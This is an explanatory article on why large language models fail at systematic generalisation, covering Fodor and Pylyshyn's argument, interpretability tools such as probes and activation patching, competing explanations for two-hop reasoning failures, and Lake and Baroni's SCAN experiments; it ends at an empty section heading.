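# Why large language models fail to generalise systematically, and what their internal representations reveal about it

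## What systematic generalisation is and how a model's internals are examined

Systematic generalisation, also called "compositional generalisation", means correctly handling new combinations of parts that a learner has met only in other combinations. For example, a person who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Large language models are neural networks that learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. Researchers have not settled how far these models generalise in this way, or what happens inside them when they fail. Cognitive scientists were already arguing about generalisation in much smaller networks in the 1980s. Since then, networks have grown, and researchers have learned to inspect the numbers a network computes between input and output, and to alter them to see what happens.

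A model can solve hard problems without generalising systematically. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a form that a computer can check step by step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published the same month, tests leading models on elementary questions. It has 136 families of questions, each made up of a seed question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout without changing the logic or the difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of the questions correctly on a single try, but it got all four questions right on all four tries in only 63.0% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and 92.4% on the same two measures.

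The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it, so the scores are weak evidence of how common such failures are in general use. Across the 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Human raters working without tools answered 90.8% of the seed questions correctly. The drop from 91.2% to 63.0% shows that a model can answer a question correctly and then fail on another try or on a near-copy, but it combines ordinary run-to-run variation with difficulty handling new combinations.

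Smaller research models provide a cleaner case, in text alone. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last is a question about someone's birth year. The prompt contains everything needed for the answer, but this is a two-hop question, which requires chaining two facts through an unstated middle item, here the person whose birth year is given. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought"), so the task tests latent reasoning. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text.

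A model can also fail an easy-looking task because it lacks one of the parts it needs to combine. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) put models into mazes without telling them how anything worked. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18 of 100 episodes between them, and none that involved a switch and a gate. An older model, Kimi K2.6, once used a key, a door, a second key and a second door in the right order, so sequences of familiar steps were possible. The researchers conclude that the models never found out what a switch does. This diagnosis is uncertain, because explaining every mechanism in the prompt did not raise the number of solves in a preliminary trial. If it is right, the failures don't show that the models were unable to recombine parts they knew.

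### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to attack connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They observed that abilities come in clusters. Anyone who can understand that one thing stands in a certain relation to another can also understand the same relation with the two things swapped. For example, no speaker can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. If people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, such gaps would be possible, because one can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest. A theory of the mind ought to explain why these gaps don't occur.

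*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates the symbolic explanation of systematicity. A symbolic system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a,b,c), a formula that contains the relation and the three people as separate pieces. A system that can build this formula has everything it needs to build I(b,a,c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". It can also infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing a with "someone", a step that would work for any name. In a connectionist network, the pattern of activity for one of these sentences need not have anything in common with the pattern for another.

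The simplest way to implement a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, is a lookup table with one row for each sentence and its meaning. The table handles all four correctly, but if the row for bRa is deleted, the other three still work and nothing about the remaining table marks it as defective. A symbolic grammar with two names, one relation and the rule that any name may stand on either side produces the same four sentences. Removing the name b leaves only aRa, adding a third name gives nine sentences, and no simple deletion leaves three. So if every mind that speaks this language turns out to have all four sentences, the grammar would explain why, and the lookup table would not.

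Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. They advised connectionists to treat networks as an account of how brains implement a symbolic system, and a network that implements such a system will behave systematically. A perfect test score therefore does not affect their argument.

The argument depends on the words "by default". Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that one can contrive a symbolic grammar in which only a may fill the first place, though this takes an extra rule that nothing motivates. Hadley (1996) objected in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* that some connectionist architectures guarantee systematicity as well as classical ones do. This leaves a claim about which designs need special stipulations to be systematic, which is much weaker than the claim that networks cannot be systematic.

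The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky disputed a different premise, that the states of a network have no constituents. Networks hold information in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the obvious way to hold several items at once is to add their vectors. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" would get the same vector as "dogs chase cats". To tell them apart, the network needs some form of role–filler binding, a record of which item (the filler) occupies which role, such as chaser or chased. It could have one vector for cats-as-chaser and an unrelated one for cats-as-chased, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected that this leaves the connection between the two sentences unexplained.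 It also requires a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a role.

In 1987, Smolensky had proposed the tensor product as a way round this in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. It multiplies a vector for the filler by a vector for the role, so that "cats" makes the same contribution wherever it appears. He concluded that network states can have constituents, and he rejected the advice to settle for implementing symbolic theories. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that he still accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to get from a network what a symbolic system has automatically.

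McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, have since asked whether ordinary networks develop such structure without being designed to. They replaced the internal vectors of several language models with ones computed from an explicit filler-and-role formula, and the models' behaviour stayed largely the same. They also edited a model's vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the other noun, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is fairly strong evidence that the models use filler-role bindings in the tasks tested, but it doesn't explain why models fail elsewhere.

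### Behaviour and representation

The lookup table passes because its four rows cover every possible question. A test of systematic generalisation has to contain something new, and the kind of novelty matters. A language with one relation and 100 names, one on each side of the relation, has 10,000 possible sentences. If a researcher trains a network on a random 99% of them and tests it on the rest, the result is ordinary held-out accuracy. This test is in-distribution, meaning that its sentences follow the statistical patterns of the training data. Coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in training, is 99%, and the network has seen each name about 99 times on each side of the relation. If the researcher instead keeps one name out of second place throughout training and then tests it there, every part is still familiar, but the test is out-of-distribution. A high score on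 the random 1% gives no assurance that the network will do well on this second test.

The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley graded such tests in 1994. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses his scale to audit current benchmarks. A system has *weak* systematicity if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, provided each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John". *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences with embedded clauses, such as "Jim knows that Mary loves John", provided the sentence patterns are familiar and each embedded word has appeared in the same position in a simple training sentence. A system has *strong* systematicity if it can handle words in positions they never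 occupied in training, as the hundred-name test above requires. Hadley thought this level was the closest to what people do.

Many benchmarks test only the weaker levels. Strong systematicity is also hard to test in deployed language models, because researchers mostly cannot tell which positions a word occupied in trillions of words of training text. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be confined to models that researchers train themselves. This is a serious limitation because those models are usually small.

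Productivity is the ability to handle inputs or outputs longer than any in training. It is separate from systematicity, since a network could recombine names flawlessly in three-word sentences and fail in ten-word ones. But Vegner and colleagues conjecture that a weakly systematic system will have no productivity at all, because a sentence of a new length must put at least one word in a position it has not occupied before.

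Vegner and colleagues call correct outputs on new combinations *behavioural systematicity*, regardless of how the model produces them. *Representational systematicity* means that the model encodes the parts and their roles internally and uses that encoding to produce the output. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about representation, while most benchmarks that cite them measure behaviour. When a shortcut can also solve the test, success is almost no evidence about representation. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) draws this conclusion from networks trained on many small grammars. Success is better evidence when the test requires new combinations. A model that passed such a test without systematic representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge outright, but confirming that it had none would require examining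 its internals.

A model's failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have no encoding of the parts and roles, or it may have one but not use it to produce the answer. Vegner and colleagues compare the second possibility to a young child who knows that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to reach for it. The two failures look the same in the outputs but would need quite different repairs.

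### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The rest of this section uses one small example, the text "The dogs near the cat", which should continue with "are". The verb has to agree with "dogs", although "cat" is closer.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer adds to the vector at each token position rather than replacing it, so every position has one running vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state.

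Each layer has two blocks. In the attention block, information moves between positions. At the position of "cat", each of several attention heads computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including that one. The better the match, the greater the weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds to the residual stream at "cat" a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position by itself: it multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by another matrix. If h is the hidden state entering the layer, attention turns it into h′ = h + attention(h), where attention also draws on the earlier positions, and the MLP block turns that into h′ + MLP(h′). (The formulas leave out some rescaling.)

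After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. In the example, the final position holds "cat", a singular noun, and "dogs" is three positions earlier. For "are" to get the highest score, at least one attention head must carry the information that the subject is plural from "dogs" towards the final position, and later layers must leave it in a form that raises the score of "are".

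When a model writes out a chain of thought, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the layers get another pass at the problem. Latent reasoning has to finish within the layers available before the answer.

### Tools for examining hidden states

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) uses subject-verb agreement to compare the main tools. The experiments below are of that type, and their figures are only illustrative.

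A **probe** is a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states at the final position from a few thousand phrases like the example, labels each phrase by whether its subject is singular or plural, and trains a simple classifier on some of them. If it labels the rest correctly, the hidden states contain the subject's number, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Vegner and colleagues point to work in which probes recovered properties irrelevant to the task. If the classifier fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for it to read.

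The **logit lens** takes a hidden state from a middle layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by the matrix the model uses at the end to turn vectors into word scores. The scores might favour "is" at layer 10, because of the nearby "cat", and "are" at layer 20. The researcher learns roughly where the prediction changes, but not which component changed it or whether the output depends on the state at layer 10. The method may also miss information that is not yet in the form of a word prediction.

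**Patching** tests whether a hidden state causally affects a model's output. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The dogs near the cat" and save its hidden states, then run it on "The dog near the cat" and, at one layer, replace the hidden state of "dog" with the saved one for "dogs". If the probability of "are" rises from 0.05 to 0.80, the difference of 0.75 is the indirect effect of that state, which means something in it shifts the output towards the plural verb. Repeating this at every layer and position shows roughly where the information moves. In early layers, only patches at "dog" should raise the probability of "are". In later layers, only patches at "cat" should do so, because attention has moved the information there. A result from one phrase may hold only for that phrase, so the experiment needs other nouns and constructions. A patch may also activate a pathway the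 model does not normally use.

In **ablation**, the researcher removes a component, for instance by setting one attention head's contribution to zero. If the model then no longer favours "are", its output depended on that head. But the head may supply something more general that the prediction needs, rather than grammatical number itself. If nothing changes, another head may have compensated for the removal.

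The **sparse autoencoder** addresses the problem of knowing what to look for inside a network. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In a plane, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so three features have to overlap. If they are 120 degrees apart, activating one produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two. Errors that arise when overlapping features are active together are called interference. Superposition also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, since one neuron might respond both to plural nouns and to comments in Python code.

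A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate each hidden state x as a sum of many candidate directions, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector. There are more directions d than x has dimensions, but training pushes most of the strengths f to zero for any given input. Ideally, one direction is active exactly when the subject is plural. The separation is imperfect, and the survey cites evidence that these features do not consistently beat simpler methods in practical tasks. Even if a direction is active for plural subjects, this shows only a correlation unless ablating or strengthening the direction changes the verb.

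For a strong claim, the survey requires that the mechanism be causally necessary, that it carry over to other words and constructions, and that there be evidence against simpler explanations based on word frequency. Few studies of failures meet all these requirements, but even a partial application of the tools can distinguish errors that look the same in the output. Suppose a model continues "The dogs near the cat" with "is". If a probe finds the plural at "dogs" but at no later position, attention probably never moved that information forward. If the probe also finds it at the final position in a late layer, the information arrived but did not affect the output. Both are routing failures, because the model had the information it needed but that information did not reach the output.

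Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained in 2024 on a numerical task that required recombining a few hidden variables. Kobayashi's team could decode those variables from the model's activations, but the model failed on out-of-distribution combinations. It succeeded once they added another network that took the decoded variables as explicit input.

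## The competing explanations and what each predicts inside a model

Suppose a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. The prompt then asks for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, and a language model gives the wrong date. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) takes this example from earlier work on models' false answers. This is a two-hop question, and its middle item, or bridge entity, is Nicolas, whom the question doesn't name.

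Researchers have at least seven explanations for failures like this one. The table gives what each predicts if the prompt also lists other people's parents and birthdays, and if the model correctly answers the direct question "When was Nicolas Chopin born?" A correct answer to that question gives the researcher working hidden states to copy from. The predictions follow from the explanations, not from experiments on this question.

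| Explanation | A probe should find | A patch should show | A repair should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the training data | "Nicolas" for familiar kinds of question, but not for this kind | Inserting "Nicolas" from the direct question restores the date | Training on other examples of the missing kind |
| No separable parts | No encoding of "father of" that carries over from some people to others | Swapping "father" for "mother" also disturbs unrelated parts of the answer | Training that favours shared, separate features; extra examples fix little beyond themselves |
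| Shifting encodings | "Nicolas" in both questions, but only with a separate probe for each context or layer | "Nicolas" restores the date at one layer and not at another | Translating between encodings, or reusing the same weights across layers |
| Interference | "Nicolas", but less reliably as the prompt gains similar names | Subtracting the overlapping "Frédéric" feature restores the date | More dimensions, or features that overlap less |
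| Routing failure | "Nicolas" or the date, as clearly in failed runs as in successful ones | Copying that state to the position that needs it restores the date | Strengthening an existing connection, with no new facts |
| Too little depth or capacity | "Nicolas" only in the last layers, or nowhere | Inserting "Nicolas" in an early layer restores the date | More layers or written steps; more data doesn't help |
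| A faulty test | The right date, as in successful runs | States from a reworded prompt restore the date | New wording, tokenisation, scoring or output limits, with the weights unchanged |

Probes test what *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls the formation of a representation, and patches test whether the model uses it. Even together, the two results may not identify the cause of a failure. Inserting "Nicolas" early should help whether the cause is missing data, a shifting encoding or too little depth, so only seeing which repair works would tell these apart.

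### Gaps in the training data

A model may fail on questions about the fathers of composers because its training text had few of them, even if it had many about the wives of presidents. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of data-centred view in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on chains of simple text functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on chains not seen in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the functions' positions and neighbours in the test chains became less like those in training. This happened even in models that had learned to write out every intermediate result.

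Their second finding was that models trained only on final answers did well on test chains when training included different chains that computed the same thing, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed all of these equivalent chains. Two chains are equivalent, for instance, when a word's most common letter is a vowel, because keeping the vowels and picking the most common letter then give the same result in either order. The models had still been trained on every function, so covering the individual functions was not enough.

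The coverage account also faces a broader objection, that saying the data lacked a combination comes close to restating the failure. To explain anything, the account has to specify in advance which gaps matter. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) predicts success from the number of training contexts that show two pieces to be interchangeable. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, derive mathematically which gaps matter for a simpler kind of learner.

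### The kernel theory

A kernel model turns each input x into a fixed list of features φ(x) and learns one weight per feature, so its output is f(x) = w·φ(x). Its answer to a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training input, where similarity is K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Lippl and Stachenfeld assume an ideal case in which similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square.

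They proved that such a model always adds up values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training. With two components, its output on a training input is

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term can store anything, so the model can fit any training set. A new pair has no stored last term, so the output is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

The model therefore cannot generalise correctly on some simple tasks. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model should output a positive number for two items from the same group and a negative number otherwise. If none of the pairs below occurred in training, the model's output for each is a sum of one term per item, such as f(A,B) = f₁(A) + f₂(B). Then f(A,B) + f(D,E) and f(A,E) + f(D,B) both equal f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(B) + f₂(E), but the first total should be positive and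 the second negative. Training on other pairs cannot remove this contradiction. The model can still rank items, by giving each one a score and subtracting one score from the other.

Even where a sum would solve the task, the model may learn the wrong sum. In one task it has to add the hidden values of two items, after training only on pairs that include at least one of p chosen items. On new pairs its answers shrink by the factor

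m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of the representation that encodes each single item. If S is 0.4, the remaining 0.2 encodes the pair as a unit. With p = 1, m is then 0.67, and the model outputs 4 where the true sum is 6. With p = 4 it outputs about 5.3. Part of what it should have learned about the items has gone into the memorised pairs, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. They also describe a shortcut bias. In a task where a context signal determines which of two features matters, the signal alone predicted two thirds of the hardest training set, and many models relied on it.

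Both effects appeared in ordinary image networks, including vision transformers. The networks gave shrunken sums and did worse than chance on the hardest context task. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, and the kernel approximation works best for networks that are very wide or have large initial weights. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) notes that in other settings, including some fine-tuning, generalisation depends on learning biases that kernel models lack. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found that networks confined to the kernel regime also fail to learn hierarchical functions efficiently, because those functions require the features to change.

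So the theory is a doubtful guide to what a large language model will do, but it does show that separable parts are not enough for systematic generalisation. A model could encode "father of" and "birthday of" separately and still fail on the Chopin question because of what its training data contained.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that models have separable parts. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce representations that are *fractured*, with one concept split into disconnected mechanisms for different contexts, and *entangled*, with functions that should be independent affecting one another. For example, a model might have one mechanism for identifying the fathers of kings and another for the fathers of composers, with only the first connected to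 the mechanism for recalling birthdays.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so a researcher can display every neuron's activity as an image. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two outputs look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the output layer, and changing any weight distorts the skull.

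For language models the evidence is mostly behavioural. In three trials of each question, GPT-3 always added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly, but always answered ten instead of nine for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues concede that GPT-4 may have unified its ways of adding, or may only have covered more cases separately. So few trials can't distinguish fractured mechanisms from gaps in the training data.

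Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull network only looks disorderly because of the axes along which researchers view its neurons. They re-expressed the activity along other axes and moved the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. The larger worry is that findings from a network trained on one picture may not apply to a model trained on trillions of words, where the variety of examples may force the model to unify concepts. Kumar and colleagues reply that data will always be sparse at the frontier of knowledge.

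There is also evidence that representations in large models are orderly. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the common assumption that a hidden state is a sum of concept vectors. If that assumption holds, a probe can look for each part separately. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that under natural conditions only one such decomposition exists, and reports supporting tests on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. The edits by McCoy and colleagues that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer also count against a strong form of the hypothesis, at least for simple sentences.

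Probes alone cannot decide between these explanations, because two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention (*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, 2025). Repairing the suspected fault and testing whether the model generalises better would give stronger evidence. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct a model's activity, and penalised the model when its activity was hard to reconstruct. With this penalty, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 generalised in about 12 times fewer training steps. They have not tried this on language models, and faster learning doesn't establish that fracture caused the delay.

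### Shifting encodings and interference

Clean features would be of little use if the model encoded the same item differently in each place it appeared. Each transformer layer has its own weights, so a lookup learned in layer 10 is not available in layer 20. If "Nicolas" emerges only at layer 15, the layer that could have supplied his birthday has already run. This layer mismatch is a leading explanation of why small transformers can fail to chain facts. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* found that transformers seem to group interchangeable inputs at specific layers and positions, which is consistent with this explanation.

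An encoding should vary with context. The representation of "Chopin" should differ somewhat between a sentence about a son and one about a pianist, and a probe that fails to transfer between the two may have failed because of a harmless difference. Only activation patching can show whether later layers can use the second representation.

Interference is a different problem. Each item has one encoding, but superposition makes the encodings overlap, as Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. In the Chopin question, the directions for "Nicolas" and "Frédéric" might overlap. Both are active, so a component that responds to the father might also respond to the son and produce the son's birthday. If interference is the cause, errors should be most common where the overlap is greatest, which makes this one of the easier explanations to test.

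Superposition alone is unlikely to explain why models fail, because it is also present when they succeed. Networks can limit interference by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together, and their non-linear steps can suppress small unwanted signals. Kumar and colleagues regard superposition as a likely consequence of fractured, entangled circuitry. If they are right, separating the features would not fix the underlying circuitry.

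### Information that does not reach the output

Models often have both facts but fail to chain them. The "compositionality gap" is the proportion of examples in which a model gets each hop right on its own but the combined question wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues documented the gap in GPT-3 models in 2022, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) confirmed it in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Missing facts cannot explain these errors. A routing failure is plausible, but the gap is equally compatible with a layer mismatch or too little depth.

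Showing that the information was present can also be uninformative. The Chopin prompt contains the correct date, so a probe at the date's tokens will find it whatever the model does. An error counts as a routing failure only if the information is in a place and form that the next step would normally use. The best evidence would be that a small change to the connection restores the answer and also works on other questions.

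### Limits of depth and capacity

Peng and colleagues asked what a single attention layer can compute with any weights at all. Their prompt lists n facts of one kind (who each person's father is) and n of another (when each father was born), then asks about one person. The answer has to appear at that person's token. The layer has H heads, each producing a vector of d numbers with p bits of precision. They proved that if

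H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

the layer must get some questions wrong.

The proof involves three imaginary people. Faye has the list of birthdays, Grace has the list of fathers, and Xavier has to answer. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace only has to tell him that the father is Nicolas. Faye knows that the question is about Frédéric but not who his father is, so she has to send all the birthdays. There are nⁿ possible lists, so this takes n log₂ n bits.

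An attention head outputs a weighted average, to which the birthday facts contribute only one vector of d numbers and one total weight, or (d + 1)p bits at p bits per number. If all H heads together carry fewer than the n log₂ n bits needed to specify the list of birthdays, at least two different lists make the same contribution. The layer then gives the same answer for both lists, so it is wrong about one of them whenever the question concerns an entry on which they differ.

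With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer can pass on 66,048 bits, so the limit takes effect at about 5,300 people. For randomly chosen facts, Peng and colleagues also give a minimum error rate of R/(3n log₂ n), where n is the number of people and R is the shortfall in bits. At 10,000 people this is about 17%. The limit does not affect a prompt with two facts about the Chopins.

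The restriction to one layer matters even more, because with two layers the first can copy "Nicolas" to the position of the question and the second can use it to find the date. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold for multiple layers, and that it covers even a plain lookup, such as where Einstein was born, if the answer must appear at a later token. Their separate result for any fixed number of layers concerns harder tasks, such as evaluating large circuits. It depends on an unproved conjecture about computer memory (L ≠ NL) and holds only for prompts above some unknown length. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument to multiple layers, using a task that chains more functions as the number of layers increases.

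Once the model has written "Nicolas Chopin" in a chain of thought, the second hop becomes an ordinary lookup. For long chains of functions, Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps, which is roughly one per function because the chain in their proof is about that long. If chain of thought fixes a failure, that is only weak evidence for the depth explanation, because writing the name also returns it to the bottom layer in its usual encoding. That would fix a layer mismatch and many routing failures too.

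A capacity result does not show what a trained model has learned. No setting of the weights can solve a task that exceeds the limit, but for a task within it, a good setting may exist that training never finds. The birth-year prompt in *Physics of Language Models* involves so few people that the facts amount to a handful of bits, yet models with billions of parameters could not beat guessing. The kernel models are a clearer case, since they can fit any training set but fail on new pairs because of how they learn. Pruthi and colleagues propose their data-centred account as an alternative to insufficient depth, and found similar trends in models with 3 and 12 layers. That weakens the depth explanation for their tasks, though a model unable to carry out a chain in one pass would also have to depend on twins in the training data.

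### Failures that the test creates

The model may have answered the Chopin question correctly but been marked wrong for writing "15 April 1771" instead of "April 15, 1771". It may also have reached an output limit, or the tokeniser may have split the year awkwardly. Wording alone can matter a great deal. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) cites three studies in which inputs with the same meaning but different tokens produced very different outputs. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Pruthi and colleagues argue that many earlier successes are artefacts of benchmarks in which test chains had close counterparts in the training data.

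This explanation is convincing for failures caused by scoring rules and output limits. It is much less convincing for failures caused by wording, because a system that understands a question should also cope with a paraphrase of it. Anyone who attributes a failure to phrasing therefore accepts that the model does not generalise systematically.

### Scaffolding as a test of the coverage explanation

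If models fail because a combination is unfamiliar, software that breaks the task into familiar pieces should let them succeed without any change to the network's design. Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab made this argument in a July 2026 post about harnesses, or scaffolding, the software that decides what text a model receives at each call. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) summarises their argument as the claim that a good harness can make an unfamiliar task look familiar. For the Chopin question, one call would find Chopin's father, and another would receive only the name "Nicolas Chopin" and look up the date.

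Zhang and colleagues tested the idea that November. In their harness, the model writes code that splits a long document and sends the pieces to fresh copies of the model. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance in training. Without it, the model often scored higher on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Training also carried over between subjects, for example from ranking texts by writing style to ranking mathematics problems.

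These results fit the coverage explanation but don't rule out others, because shorter inputs also reduce interference and the number of steps that one pass has to perform. Zhang and colleagues also count a call as in-distribution if the model can reliably solve it, whether or not anything similar occurred in training. Their claim is therefore close to saying that models succeed when they can do each step. Their results also include failures of transfer. Training a stronger model on the short tasks raised its average on eight harder benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5. The average reached 58.5 after training on artificial tasks that the researchers had designed around suitable ways of dividing up those benchmarks.

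The model from that last experiment solved a selected set of tasks 97.5% of the time when given them individually. When given four in a row, it solved all four only 55.2% of the time, although independent successes at the single-task rate would give about 90%. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy lowered the four-task success rate to 47.2%, and training the model to do so raised it to 77.5%.

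## Artificial commands: the SCAN experiments

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested recurrent networks, the leading machine translation models at the time, against Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They designed SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP.

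SCAN has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and fixed rules translate each command into a sequence drawn from six possible actions. "Opposite" adds a second turn, so "jump opposite left" is LTURN LTURN JUMP. "Around" repeats the turn and the action four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them, "and" joins two commands in order, and "after" reverses the order. "Jump opposite left after walk around left" means LTURN WALK four times, then LTURN LTURN JUMP. Anyone who has learned these rules from other verbs needs only the meaning of "jump" to carry out every command that contains it.

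A recurrent network, the encoder, reads a command one word at a time and updates a hidden state with each word. A second network, the decoder, then produces the actions one by one. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of the best configuration on each split.

| Split | Commands in the test set | Best accuracy |
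|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Turn left | All longer commands with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Add-jump | All longer commands with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The random split is in-distribution, and one network scored about 93% on it after training on only 4% of the commands. The length split is harder to interpret, partly because many of the best network's errors came from stopping at the wrong point. Its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) also identifies a gap in the training data. "Walk around left thrice" needs 24 actions, which is too long for the training set, so phrases of this form never appear there, but about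 80% of the test commands contain one. A systematic learner should still manage them, because "around" and "thrice" both appear in training.

### Why "turn left" transferred and "jump" did not

In training, the phrase "turn left" and the word "jump" each appeared only as a complete command. But the action LTURN also appeared in the outputs for commands such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only on its own. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the data. A transformer then scored nearly 100% on the new "jump" commands, so it could handle a new input word whose action had already appeared in longer sequences.

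Even the success with "turn left" didn't look like rule-following. A typical network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. For example, it got "jump right and turn left" wrong but "jump right and turn left twice" right.

Lake and Baroni also compared the encoder's final hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The state for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", with a similarity of only 0.15. "Jump twice" was similarly isolated, which suggests that the network never encoded "jump" as the same kind of word as the other verbs. If so, the network failed because it lacked this information, not because it failed to route it. The evidence is only correlational, since Lake and Baroni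 didn't alter the states.

Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The network could learn the pattern, but only gradually, whereas a learner that had found the rule would need no such examples.

A small translation experiment gave a similar result. A network that saw "I am daxy" with its French translation 1,000 times during training correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". It correctly translated all eight corresponding sentences containing "tired", a word it had seen in 80 different constructions.

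### Changing the architecture

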